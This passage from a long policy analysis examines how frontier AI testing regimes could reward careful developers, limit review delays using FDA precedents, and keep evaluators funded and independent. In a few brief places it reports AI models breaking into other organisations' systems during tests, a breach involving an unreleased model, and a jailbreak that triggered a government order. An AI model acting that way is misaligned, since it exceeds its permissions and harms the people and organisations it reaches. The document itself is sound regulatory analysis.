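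The law also does little to reward developers for doing well on safety tests. It mentions only that an audit was performed, not what the auditor found. It defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and no developer has to have one. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria don't endorse any AI system, which makes the audit less useful in advertising. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the criteria for choosing verifiers are due by 1 May 2027.

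Under a bill in Ohio, as Hadfield and Freedman describe it, a developer that submits to verification by a licensed body earns a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. This seems a sensible compromise, since it gives developers a reason to take part and still lets victims win by proving that the developer was careless. But the presumption should depend on passing the current tests, because if submitting were enough, careless developers would get the same protection as careful ones.

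### When care pays

A hypothetical example shows how good a test must be to reward care. Suppose being careful costs a developer $40 million and delays its model by one week. Each week of delay costs $50 million, so care costs $90 million. If the model fails its review, a six-week delay costs the developer $300 million.

Taking care reduces a developer's expected cost only if it lowers the chance of failing by more than 90/300, or 30 percentage points. The table gives that cost under three tests.

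| Careless models that fail | Careful models that fail | Expected cost of carelessness | Expected cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $150m | $120m |
| 35% | 10% | $105m | $120m |
| 50% | 25% | $150m | $165m |

With the test in the top row, a developer saves $30 million by being careful, but with either of the others it saves $15 million by being careless. The middle test passes too many carelessly built models, and the bottom one fails too many carefully built ones. Both faults weaken the developer's incentive equally, because in each case care lowers the chance of failing by only 25 percentage points.

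Heavier penalties can partly make up for a poor test. If care lowers the chance of failing by 25 percentage points, a failure has to cost more than $360 million, or just over seven weeks, for care to be worth the expense. If care lowers it by only ten points, a failure has to cost more than $900 million, or 18 weeks. If models from careful and careless developers fail equally often, no penalty is heavy enough to make care worth the expense.

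Careful developers also face these penalties, because some of their models fail by mistake. A 10% chance of losing $300 million costs them $30 million on average. If the penalty rises to $900 million, they lose $90 million on average, and some may decide that releasing a model in that market isn't worth the risk.

A reward for passing has the same effect on the decision as an equal penalty for failing. Let p be the chance that a careless model fails, q the chance that a careful one fails, L the loss from failing, V the value of any reward for passing, and c the cost of care. Care pays if

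(p − q) × (L + V) > c

If the test fails 35% of careless models and 10% of careful ones, a safe harbour worth just over $60 million to the developer would therefore make care profitable. Careful developers would prefer this to a heavier penalty. But the 65% of careless models that pass would also earn the safe harbour, and the people they harm would bear part of the cost.

Reducing the cost of care may be easier. If a developer could do its extra safety work while the testers were reviewing the model, that work wouldn't delay the release. It would then cost only $40 million, and would be worth the money whenever it lowered the chance of failing by more than about 13 percentage points. Even the two weaker tests in the table would be good enough to justify it.

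The example leaves out the harm that a bad model does to other people. Most developers presumably care about that harm to some extent and would take some precautions even at a loss. The example also assumes that developers know their chances of failing, but they could only guess these for a test they had never taken.

### What the "Frontier Lab" label rewards

The formula also shows why the prestige that Hassabis offers is a weak incentive for responsibility. The label depends only on benchmark scores, so being careful doesn't make a developer more likely to get it. The difference in probability is therefore zero, which makes the incentive zero however much prestige the label carries.

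Being careful may even make it harder for a company to get the Frontier Lab label. Engineers and computers that it uses to strengthen its safeguards aren't available to raise its scores, and a company that waits an extra week gets the label a week later.

The remedy is to use two labels. The testing body could call a developer "covered" once its model met the threshold, and reserve the honour for developers whose current models had passed and whose safety practices had also passed an inspection. Fathom's seal is closer to this because a developer can lose it. A pass-or-fail seal still gives no credit for exceeding the standard, so the body might add a higher grade for unusually good safeguards.

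### Terms that a careless developer would refuse

A regulator might also be able to offer terms that careless developers would turn down. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their setup, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps the price it can charge for its service based on how its AI model performs on test data. Under a good set of licences, developers that break the regulator's requirement can't expect to earn back the fee whichever licence they choose, while every developer that meets it can expect a profit under at least one.

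One type of licence works like a series of bets. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The developer pays $10 million to enter, and its licence starts at the same value. Each refusal multiplies the value by 1.05, and each failure to refuse multiplies it by 0.55. For a model that refuses exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

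so its developer can expect no profit. A model that refuses 98 out of 100 requests turns the $10 million into about $360 million, unless the regulator caps the licence at a lower figure. A model that refuses 80 out of 100 is left with about $3,000. The developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, and these terms make it risk its own money on that knowledge.

Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only for some requirements. Apart from a technical condition, the requirement must be one that any random mixture of failing models would also fail.

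Many sensible requirements break this rule. Suppose a model passes if it helps with at most 10% of dangerous hacking requests and at most 10% of dangerous biology requests. A company has one model that helps with 0% of the hacking requests and 18% of the biology requests, and another with the opposite results. Both models fail, but if the company picks one at random to answer each request, the service helps with 9% of each kind and passes. Neither model is any safer, and an attacker can repeat a request until the weaker model answers it.

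The regulator could prevent this by requiring the two percentages to add up to no more than 10. But that would exclude a model that helps with 6% of each kind, even though it genuinely meets the original requirement. Singh and colleagues show that with a checklist of separate requirements, the regulator usually has to let some mixtures through, turn away some compliant developers or choose a different requirement, such as a weighted average.

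They also ran small experiments. In one, a simulated developer randomly mixed three prohibited patterns of results. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a profitable licence, while one that also prohibited mixtures did not. In another, they trained two models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The first tended to rely on the background, because 95% of the water birds in its training data appeared in front of water. The second model's training was designed to reduce this reliance. With an entry fee of 15 units and a cap of 250, the second model's licence reached the cap, while the first model's never recovered the fee.

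These experiments are far from frontier AI, and no AI regulator sets a developer's prices according to its test results. The theory also assumes that regulators see only a model's answers. Inspectors with access to the company's servers could discover the coin toss and test each model separately. For now, the result is most useful to officials for checking whether a proposed rule would let a company pass by mixing two failing models.

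### What happens when developers compete for scores

Singh and colleagues assume that one developer's choices don't affect another's profits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and simulates a market with six developers, a benchmark organisation, a regulator, the media, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers.

Each simulated developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark combines these abilities into a weighted score. Developers can't see the exact weights, but they learn about them by comparing their scores with the scores they expected. In each of 40 monthly rounds, they divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Customers use the published scores to help choose a developer, but their satisfaction depends on the developer's true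 abilities.

Dave and colleagues then compared public benchmarks with private ones, which hide the questions and the weights. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the test. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities gained credit under the hidden weights.

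Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but developers can still learn what earns points and may neglect everything else. In the simulation, the benchmarks on average gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did, and late in a run they gave safety less weight than customers did. If a benchmark gives coding five times the weight of safety, a developer that can improve either by ten points will choose coding, whether or not it has seen the questions. A testing body that wants safer models has to give safety enough weight in the result, or make it a separate condition that a high coding score can't offset.

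The simulation can't show how large this effect is in the real market. Dave and colleagues chose the abilities and the customers' needs by hand, so their assumptions partly determine the gap. Language models played the organisations in some runs and fixed rules did in the others, but there were too few language-model runs to support firm statistical conclusions. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and their result is best read as a warning to check what a secret test rewards.

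### The ratchet effect

A developer that does well this quarter may face a harder standard next quarter because of it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers often held back production because a factory that beat its target one year could expect a higher one the next. Martin Weitzman published a mathematical model of the problem in 1980.

The effect can remove nearly all of a reward. Suppose a developer gains $10 million a quarter for each point by which its safeguards beat the standard, perhaps because its reviews go faster. After every quarter, the testing body moves the developer's standard halfway towards its latest result. If the developer does one point better for a single quarter, it gains $10 million. Its standard is then 0.5 points higher than it would have been in the next quarter, 0.25 points higher in the one after, and so on. These increases add up to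 one point, so the developer gradually loses the whole $10 million.

It comes out ahead only because money now is worth more than money later. If the body moves the standard by a fraction λ of the gap each period, and the developer discounts future money at a rate r per period, the developer keeps a share of the reward equal to

r/(r + λ)

With λ at 0.5 and r at 5% a quarter, that share is about 9%, or $0.9 million of the $10 million. A developer that has found a much better way to block jailbreaks might reasonably hold the method back until it is needed to pass.

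The ratchet effect occurs when the body raises the standard because a developer did well, for example by making 99% the new minimum after seeing that a developer can block 99% of attacks. Raising the minimum because attackers have found a more dangerous technique doesn't cause the effect, since the standard would have risen however well the developer had done. Hassabis says his regime could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, which is a response to danger and shouldn't discourage good results. New test questions don't cause the effect either, provided the body puts the old and new editions of the test on one scale and keeps the required level the same.

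The problem is worst for safeguards and other precautions that customers hardly notice. General capability is less vulnerable, because customers pay for better models whatever the regulator does. The problem is also worse when there are few developers, because one company's result can then move the standard for the whole industry.

Fixing the standard in advance lets developers keep more of the reward. If the body in the example changed the standard only once a year, a developer that did better throughout the year would keep about 30% of the benefit instead of 9%. The regulator of British water companies similarly limits their prices for five years at a time, and a company that cuts its costs keeps much of the saving until the next review. Five years would be far too long for AI, but the body could reasonably renew its questions each quarter and its required level once a year.

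A fixed standard may become too weak before the year ends, so the body would need an exception that lets it tighten the standard when new evidence of danger emerges. Evidence that developers can do better than the rules require should not trigger the exception, or developers would again have a reason to hold back. The body could instead base each developer's next standard on the other developers' results. Doing well would then not raise a developer's own standard, though a small group of companies could still agree to hold back together.

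### The race between developers

Developers might skip precautions even if they would all be better off taking them. Hassabis describes the industry as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. The problem is easiest to see with two companies.

In another invented example, this time without any test, a careful company again spends $40 million and waits a week. If only one company waits, $50 million of its business moves to its rival. Each careless company also adds $60 million to both companies' expected losses, because a serious accident could turn customers and governments against the whole industry. The table shows one company's gain or loss for each combination of choices.

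| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | −$40m | −$150m |
| Company is careless | −$10m | −$120m |

The company loses less by being careless, whatever its rival does. Carelessness reduces its loss from $40 million to $10 million if the rival is careful, and from $150 million to $120 million if the rival is careless. The rival faces the same choice, so both are careless and each loses $120 million, although each would have lost only $40 million if both had been careful. Neither can reduce its loss by changing course alone, and a promise to be careful does little to help if the other company can't check it.

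Now suppose a rule makes both companies wait a week before release, whether or not they use the time well, so neither takes business from the other. A company that skips the safety work still saves $40 million, but it adds $60 million to its own expected losses, so doing the work becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Inspectors would only have to check that both companies had waited, which is much easier than checking how careful they had been.

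The rule works here because a careless company bears enough of the damage itself. If carelessness added only $30 million to a company's own losses, the company would still be $10 million better off skipping the work. The testing body would then need a test that distinguishes carefully developed models from carelessly developed ones, and a penalty for failing it. The common waiting period would still help by removing one cost of care, the loss of customers to a faster rival.

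A rule has this effect only if it binds everyone who competes for the same customers. If a third company is exempt, it can take business from the other two while they wait, and they will press for the rule's repeal. This is one reason Hassabis would cover foreign models sold in the United States, though that wouldn't stop American companies from losing customers abroad. The main difficulty with voluntary schemes like California's is that a careful developer may bear costs that its rivals avoid. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only governments can set a minimum for everyone.

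The testing body could also accidentally make the race worse by revealing how capable each developer's models are. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger could increase as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows its rivals are close behind has more reason to skip precautions. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which exaggerates the pressure in an ordinary market. Still, the testing body could limit this risk by waiting a few months to publish detailed capability scores, while immediately publishing whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

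## Limiting delay and protecting competition

A waiting period that binds every developer stops hasty companies from taking customers from careful ones, but all customers still have to wait. Whether that slows innovation depends on which effect people mean. A finished model may reach the public later. Its developer may have to spend money and engineers' time on the review, or struggle to plan because nobody knows what officials will want. Start-ups may stay out of the market. Research itself may slow down, so that better models take longer to build.

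Delay and uncertainty don't always rise together. A long review under fixed rules delays every release, but companies can plan for it. Officials who intervene rarely and without warning delay few models, but they make it hard for every company to plan. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* adds that no single measure captures innovation, and that higher research spending may just reflect compliance costs. Officials who judged a testing regime by developers' research budgets could therefore mistake compliance spending for innovation.

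### How much delay thirty days causes

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model to lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stayed in first place for about seven weeks. Thirty days is 61% of that, so a 30-day review might seem to use up most of a developer's lead.

A 30-day review would shorten a developer's lead only if its rivals faced no review. Suppose one company could release the best model on day 0, and a rival could overtake it on day 49. If only the first company waits 30 days, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If both wait, they release on days 30 and 79, and the lead still lasts 49 days. Customers get both models a month late. At Epoch's estimated rate of progress, 14 points a year, the best public model would score about 1.2 points less than it otherwise would, and that gap wouldn't grow with each release.

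Delays hurt makers of medical devices more than AI developers because device patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device under protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model of this loss, in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. An AI model has no such expiry date. Its lead lasts until a rival releases its next model, and a common rule would delay that release too.

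The delay is also shorter than the review if the review overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. The table assumes that the review takes 30 days and that, after finishing a model, a developer needs 25 days to run its own safety tests, write documentation and set up servers.

| When testers get the model | Review ends | Delay to release | Share of a seven-week lead lost if rivals face no review |
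|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days before it is finished, as a near-final version | Day 20 | None | 0% |
| The day it is finished | Day 30 | 5 days | 10% |
| 10 days later | Day 40 | 15 days | 31% |
| 25 days later, when the developer is otherwise ready | Day 55 | 30 days | 61% |

In the top row, testers have five days left to repeat a few tests on the finished version. If they find a fault that takes two weeks to fix, the release will still be delayed, but the delay seems to come from the fault rather than the test. Developers who keep changing a model until the last moment will benefit less from starting early.

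The law would need to state 30 days as the maximum length of a review. Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", but Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described his plan as at least 30 days. If 30 days became the minimum, developers would have to wait that long even when a review finished early.

Waiting for a review to start could delay a model longer than the review itself. About 64 of the models on Epoch's list beat the Frontier Model Forum's moving threshold when they came out in the 333 days between early September 2025 and early August 2026. If each had needed a 30-day review, testers would have had about six reviews under way at any time. If they had enough staff for only five at once, about nine models would be waiting after a year, and the next one would wait eight weeks for its review to start.

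Testing required only before release need not slow research, because a developer can keep using its model internally while testers examine it. Rules that also cover internal use, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes, would address dangers that arise before release, but they could delay work on the next model as well as the sale of the current one.

### What medical regulation suggests

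Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in May 2026 that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", according to Carvao. He was responding to that month's federal testing agreements, but the objection applies equally to Hassabis's later plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed products before sale for decades, so its record gives some idea of how fast federal review is and what speeds it up.

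*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) uses FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new category with the first competitor to follow it. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was and much more to do with procedure. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40% once the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would assess it. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

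This is a comparison of past approvals, not an experiment. The FDA may tend to publish guidance once its staff understand a technology, in which case reviews would have got faster anyway. Earlier research found that pioneers have an advantage in drug approval. Stern's explanation, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, is that drugs are a fairly uniform category that has been regulated for decades. Frontier models have no such history, so devices seem the closer comparison.

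The 7.2-month figure doesn't carry over to AI, where the typical leader would have lost first place long before then. The finding about guidance probably does, which is awkward for dynamic testing. If a testing body rewrote its whole procedure every quarter, the first developer to arrive each quarter would be in much the same position as Stern's pioneers. The body can avoid most of this by changing the test questions but keeping the application, pass rule and timetable stable. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that guidance serve as a genuine safe harbour and that companies be able to resolve doubts with the regulator before launch.

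Hiring more reviewers can also shorten the wait. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more staff. According to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and about two-thirds of the fall was due to the law. That would be an average saving of more than six months per drug. ITIF is Castro's think tank, so he presumably accepts that the federal government can work faster.

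*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. Median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fee law to 9.9 months after another reform in 2012. Congress and the FDA also created several faster routes to approval over those years, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from fees.

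Extra staff would speed up AI testing in the same way if a backlog were causing the delay. They would help less with work that takes a fixed time, such as a study in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory. AI testers also have to produce much of their evidence during the review, while FDA reviewers mostly examine evidence that companies have already collected.

The fee law also brought deadlines, which may have made some reviews less careful. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found a disproportionate number of approvals in the two months before the deadlines. He told the Harvard News Office (2008) that these drugs were two to three times more likely to leave the market over safety concerns than drugs approved in the months after the deadline.

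Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) acknowledge in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that later researchers have questioned how robust that result is, but they found a similar pattern around informal deadlines. December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals, about twice the average for other months, although the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and other differences. They couldn't measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs sooner, so they don't conclude that the rush was harmful overall. Still, AI testers on day 29 would very likely feel some pressure to finish.

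### The cost of having no procedure

A developer that avoids a formal review may still face intervention. ARI says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The events of June 2026 are much stronger evidence that the criteria are unspecified than that the government regularly prevents releases.

Financial Express' *Trump admin asks OpenAI to ‘stagger’ GPT 5.6 release* reports that the order of 12 June gave Anthropic only hours to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models it had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, to about 20 initial partners according to Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*. Both restrictions were temporary. Axios also counted two cases of "improvised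 regulation" that summer. Two cases in a month are serious, but the phrase "regularly preventing" releases overstates what happened.

The government cited national security but published no standard that a developer could try to meet. Mint, relaying Bloomberg, reported that companies didn't know whom to brief, what technical information to share or how far in advance to share it. The Anthropic order came from the Commerce Department and the OpenAI request from the White House, according to CNN, as relayed by Philenews' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος φοβάται το GPT 5.6 και θέτει περιορισμούς στην κυκλοφορία*. Anthropic believed a narrow jailbreak had prompted the order, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

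The administration had earlier put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell whether that dispute had anything to do with the June order. Publishing one would have protected both the company and honest officials.

Anthropic's negotiations took about two and a half weeks, less than the longest review Hassabis proposes. The freeze was probably still more harmful than a planned 30-day wait, because customers lost a product they were already using and other developers did not know whether they would be next.

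However, a review before release might not have prevented it. If Anthropic was right about the cause, it was a jailbreak that researchers demonstrated after the models went on sale. A law meant to replace improvisation must therefore also limit what officials can do after a model has passed. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

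### Start-ups, open models and foreign rivals

According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson warned that requests for an antitrust waiver, like Amodei's, could look like "moat digging", or building barriers to keep competitors out. This objection is strong against rivals agreeing on when to release their models, but much weaker against a public rule that requires each developer to give testers access, because the developers don't have to agree on anything.

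Even a fair rule can favour large companies. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell must raise another $10 million to survive a month's delay, while Google can rely on revenue from its other products. Consistent with this concern, Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them.

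Large developers might also get faster reviews, though evidence from drug regulation is mixed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites Olson's finding that larger and more experienced firms had faster reviews, although this advantage shrank after the fee law. Carpenter and colleagues found that a firm's characteristics made little or no difference. An AI testing body could check for favouritism by publishing separate waiting times for large and small developers.

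Testing can help newcomers too. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices under European and American rules and found signs that the stricter American requirements produced valuable information about quality. A bank may hesitate to buy from an AI company it has never heard of, so a credible test result could help an unknown developer more than it would help Google.

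In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball objects to licensing more broadly, arguing that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one FDA-style body and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. The variety of risks is a good reason for the law to list the dangers that can stop a release. Hassabis's plan extends to "other high-risk domains", which could come to mean almost anything.

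If a closed model has a dangerous skill, its developer can pass by adding strong safeguards. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the same rule might permanently ban the release of an open model with that skill. For a developer whose whole purpose is to publish models, a ban would be a much heavier burden than a 30-day delay.

Testers can reduce the burden by asking how much danger the release would add. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another achieves little. If the model would give attackers something new, a ban may be right, because nobody can recall the files once they are released. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the body's board, and they would probably argue about how much added danger justifies a ban.

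Foreign developers might escape the rule when they release models outside the American market, so American developers could have to wait while some competitors abroad don't. But a month matters less against foreign competitors than it does between American laboratories. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro about seven months after Google did. If that lag is typical, a full 30-day delay would leave the American lead at about six months. Carvao notes that China's 2023 rules also require security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public.

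### Ways to limit the delay

A deadline protects developers from an endless review, but drug regulation suggests that it also encourages rushed decisions. To reduce that risk, the testing body could list each test as passed, failed or unfinished when the deadline arrives, so that reviewers don't have to claim a conclusion they haven't reached. The clock should start only when testers have working access, so that a developer can't use up the time by delaying access, and it should stop if the developer changes the model substantially.

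What happens when a tester misses its deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If a model can't go on sale until it passes, a slow tester can block it without finding anything wrong. The alternative is to approve the model automatically unless the tester objects in time. American drug companies, for example, may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing their plans unless the FDA puts it on hold. But a trial exposes a limited number of patients, under doctors' supervision. Releasing a model to the whole public because its testers were short of staff would be much riskier.

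One solution is staged access. If the tester hasn't objected by day 30, the developer could release the model to a limited group, and to everyone on day 45 unless the tester had by then found a specific danger. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would review some drugs approved in busy periods again before making the approval final. During the limited stage, the developer of an open model would run the model only on its own servers, because people given the files could easily make them public.

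Staged access can distort competition among customers. A bank that gets a new model two weeks before its rivals has an advantage, so whoever chooses the early customers has some power over the market. During the GPT-5.6 episode, Sam Altman accepted the case for thorough safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The developer could choose the early customers instead, under published conditions such as security checks and monitoring. It could still favour some customers over others, which is a reason to keep the limited stage short.

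Exempting less capable models saves the most work. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared established types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strict class with similar types whose rules stayed the same. After moves from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315%, and the number of new entrants rose by 600%. Serious adverse events didn't rise significantly after these moves, and they fell after moves from the middle class to the lightest.

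Innovation increased most among small, inexperienced firms. But Rogers studied devices whose failures were already well understood, and he warns that relaxing the rules too early can raise risk. He also attributes part of the safety improvement to lawsuits, because firms in the lightest class lost a legal defence they had under stricter rules. His results so far support lighter treatment for models that resemble well-tested ones, but not for the first model with a new dangerous skill.

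A short review could serve this purpose better than a complete exemption. If a model scored no higher than already cleared models on any test of a dangerous skill, testers might need only five days to confirm the scores and check the model's safeguards. If 50 of the 64 models above had qualified, testers would have had about two reviews under way at a time instead of six.

Exemptions based on company size can discourage growth. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies hesitate to invest when hiring more people would bring them under stricter regulation, according to MIT Sloan. An exemption based on a model's abilities avoids that effect, though it may tempt a developer to keep the model's score down instead.

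### Slowing down on purpose

Hassabis says his framework would support innovation, yet he would also let the standards body coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". These aims can be consistent, since a government may want fast reviews in ordinary times and the power to stop dangerous work in an emergency. But Hassabis doesn't say what evidence would justify a slowdown, who would decide or when it would end. Without those details, developers can't plan for a slowdown as they can for a 30-day review.

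Many people who favour slower development don't see the delay as a drawback. Hassabis writes that progress at the frontier is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face breach, the risk from swarms of misaligned agents, and AI systems that help to build better ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed his call.

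Suppose researchers need two years to learn how to control models that score 14 points higher than today's on Epoch's index. At the current pace, developers will have those models in one year, a year before anyone knows how to control them. At half that pace, researchers would know how to control the models by the time they arrived. A 30-day review would make almost no difference, because it delays the release by a month while the laboratory goes on training the next model.

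Mark Zuckerberg replied that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in internal tests, which lent his claim some support. But a company has a stronger incentive to withhold a faulty product than to stop research that a rival will continue. Jensen Huang opposed new regulation and dismissed warnings of human extinction as unscientific, though even he said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down.

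A slowdown would also postpone whatever good the models might do. If AI can speed up drug discovery, as Hassabis expects, some patients would die waiting for new drugs. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to make models safer, and companies earning less might cut their safety budgets. An American slowdown could also let China take the lead. With a seven-month lag, Chinese developers who kept working would catch up about seven months into a complete American halt. An opinion article in the Observer reports that China suspects American calls for a slowdown are an attempt to keep it from catching up.

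The article proposes slowing deployment but not development, so laboratories and chip makers could carry on as they are. That would satisfy people who mainly fear misuse by the public, but not those who fear what a model might do inside the laboratory. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

A body that runs routine reviews is also a poor choice to order a slowdown, especially if the laboratories fund it, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from jointly deciding to produce less. Leaving that decision to the federal government would be safer, since it could publish its evidence, set an end date and answer to a court. The testing body could supply the evidence and otherwise concentrate on finishing its reviews on time.

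## Paying for the testers and keeping them independent

A testing body needs enough people, computers and unused test questions to finish its reviews on time. Whoever pays for these may gain influence over the results.

### What continuous testing costs

Expert staff are probably the hardest thing to find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier models. They add that a body overseeing such a lucrative industry has to offer more than government salaries.

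New tests are expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and four editions a year would cost $4 million to $8 million, not counting the cost of running the models. Testers also ought to tell software makers about the flaws, but once the makers publish their fixes, the answers can end up in models' training data.

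Testers also need computers secure enough to hold unreleased models that foreign governments might want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

In May 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the cost of CAISI's existing tasks. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, nearly twice the $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million, and bringing in frontier AI experts would cost $3.5 million. Computing, contractors and other staff raise the total to as much as $84 million. If these estimates are about right, a regime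 that keeps replacing its tests will spend more on developing them than on running them.

CAISI has far less than that. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts its budget at $15 million. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The two figures may count different things, but Canal's kind of hacking test alone could cost a quarter to half of even the larger one.

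UK AISI reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. They give no headcount for CAISI, but its budget would support roughly 12 to 20 technical staff at UK AISI's ratio of funding to technical staff. Among the private evaluators, they put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at about 15 to 20.

A testing body can save money by checking some things less often. Brundage and colleagues would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine models after events such as a release or a serious incident, and use software to track daily changes in how public models behave. Shared tools would also help. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems isn't keeping up with their abilities, and calls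 for public, standardised testing tools.

### Why evaluators depend on developers

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, often pay them, and decide how much the evaluators can see, so even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days, KPBS reports. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard that calls for them to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes short deadlines, limited access and limited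 information as common problems. The paper also notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

An evaluator that refused such terms would learn nothing about the model, and the developer could release it anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But it acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship".

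Outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator has been too friendly to the developer. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified the break-ins.

Being paid by the developer makes an evaluator more dependent on it. AEF-1 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator could still lose future contracts over a harsh report. Suppose it charges $1 million per review, a developer orders four a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that developer by 30 percentage points. Over three years, the harsh report would cost the evaluator an average of $3.6 million in revenue, more than three times its fee for the review.

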